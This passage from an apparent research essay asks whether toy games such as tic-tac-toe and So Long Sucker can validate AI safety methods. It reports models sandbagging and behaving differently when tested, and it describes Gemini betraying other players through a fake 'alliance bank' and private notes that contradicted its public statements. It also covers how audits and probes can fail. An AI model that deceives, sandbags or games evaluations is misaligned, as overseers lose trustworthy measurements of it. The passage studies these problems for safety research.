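Skills do not always transfer even between games. When *MARSHAL* (2025) trained one model on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, the model became much worse at games other than poker. Self-play avoided most of this damage. Practice at games can improve a model's reasoning on other tasks, but this seems to be largely because it gives the model general reasoning practice, and it generally helps most when the model has plenty of room to improve.

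### Differences between games and ordinary use

Some obstacles to transfer are easier to remove than others. One game is only one task, but researchers can add more games. In GameSmith, transfer grew with the number of different games, and Molfetta and colleagues got better results in both mathematics and unfamiliar games when they varied the rules. New games also make it easier to tell reasoning from recall, which is hard with tic-tac-toe and Nim because the text that models learn from covers them thoroughly.

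A closed set of positions is harder to give up, because exact testing depends on it. A researcher can check a probe on all 5,478 tic-tac-toe boards, but nobody can list every request a model might receive. For example, an auditor who had not thought of the double negatives in the sandbagging audit would not have included them in a test.

A game of tic-tac-toe ends within nine moves, and the result has no later consequences for the model. A model that sandbags to make its release more likely has a goal beyond the test, and has to pursue it consistently across many conversations. A researcher can write such a goal into the prompt, as the experiments on deliberate failure did, but a model may use different mechanisms to follow a goal from a prompt and to pursue one that arose in training.

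Models may also detect that they are being tested. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cites evidence that leading models can behave differently during evaluations. A request to play tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent looks very much like a test, so good behaviour in the game may not predict behaviour elsewhere. GPT-5.4 worked longer on its Connect Four program when the request sounded casual, although the reason was unclear.

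Even lengthening a game can change the result. In January 2026, an independent experimenter had four models play So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. Its four players make agreements with one another but eventually have to betray an ally to win. The experiment covered 162 games, some with three chips per player and others with seven.

| Model | Three chips, about 17 turns | Seven chips, about 54 turns |
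|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% of games won | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 90% |

Anyone who had tested only the short game would have picked the wrong model as the stronger player. The experimenter attributes the reversal to Gemini's skill at deception. For instance, Gemini offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", then later closed the bank and kept the chips. The models could also write private notes, which in 107 cases contradicted what they told the other players.

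A simpler explanation is that long games give models more chances to lose track and make a disastrous mistake. A reader who tried the game reported that Kimi K2, one of the other two models, kept confusing who held which chips. So Long Sucker has no table of exact values, so nobody can tell how much each model lost through mistakes and how much through being deceived.

Gemini's behaviour also depended on its opponents. When four copies of Gemini played one another, the alliance bank disappeared and they took turns in an agreed rotation. The experimenter suggests that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players. But copies of one model are also likely to propose similar plans and accept them, which would make cooperation easier even if Gemini did not judge the other players' strength.

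### Can a game at least rule a method out?

Defenders of toy domains can accept all these differences. They argue that if a lie detector fails in a game where researchers know every answer, nobody should trust it where they don't. On this view, games can be used to rule out a method even if they can't show that it works elsewhere.

The strength of this argument depends on two probabilities. Let a be the chance that a method that works on ordinary models would also pass in the game, and let b be the chance that a method that doesn't work on them would pass anyway. Then:

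odds after passing = odds before × a / b

odds after failing = odds before × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working, a is 0.95 and b is 0.6. Passing raises that chance to only about 61%, while failing lowers it to about 11%. A failure is then much stronger evidence than a pass, as the argument claims. But if a is 0.7, a failure lowers the chance only to about 43%, which is little reason to abandon the method. These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured a and b for games.

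Several results in this field show how a test on a small model could lead researchers to reject a good method. For example, linear probes first seemed to fail on Othello-GPT because the labels were badly chosen.

A method may also need something that the test model lacks. Reading a model's written reasoning might expose a sandbagging model that reasons through its plan, but not a password-locked one, which learned to fail without reasoning about it. This method can't be tested on Othello-GPT at all, since that network outputs only moves.

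Model size can also reverse a result. Keeping the steerer away from style features lowered the smaller Gemma model's mathematics score but raised the larger one's. Even then, the larger model scored far below its level without steering, so the restriction only partly repaired the damage.

Results from games are much more secure when they reject a general rule, because one clear counterexample disproves it, however small the game. Aguilar Martín's chess-like game showed that a program can predict every move in a sample of random games and still lack a rule that decides real games. Baldwin's experiments showed that an accurate probe can supply a poor steering direction. Such counterexamples don't show how often a rule fails elsewhere.

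Researchers may also err in the other direction, by improving a method until it passes an easy test and then trusting it. The auditors' prompts and transcript checks had mostly worked in their practice round, where the opposing team made little effort to fool them. Against a serious opponent, the same kinds of checks led them to accuse three harmless models.
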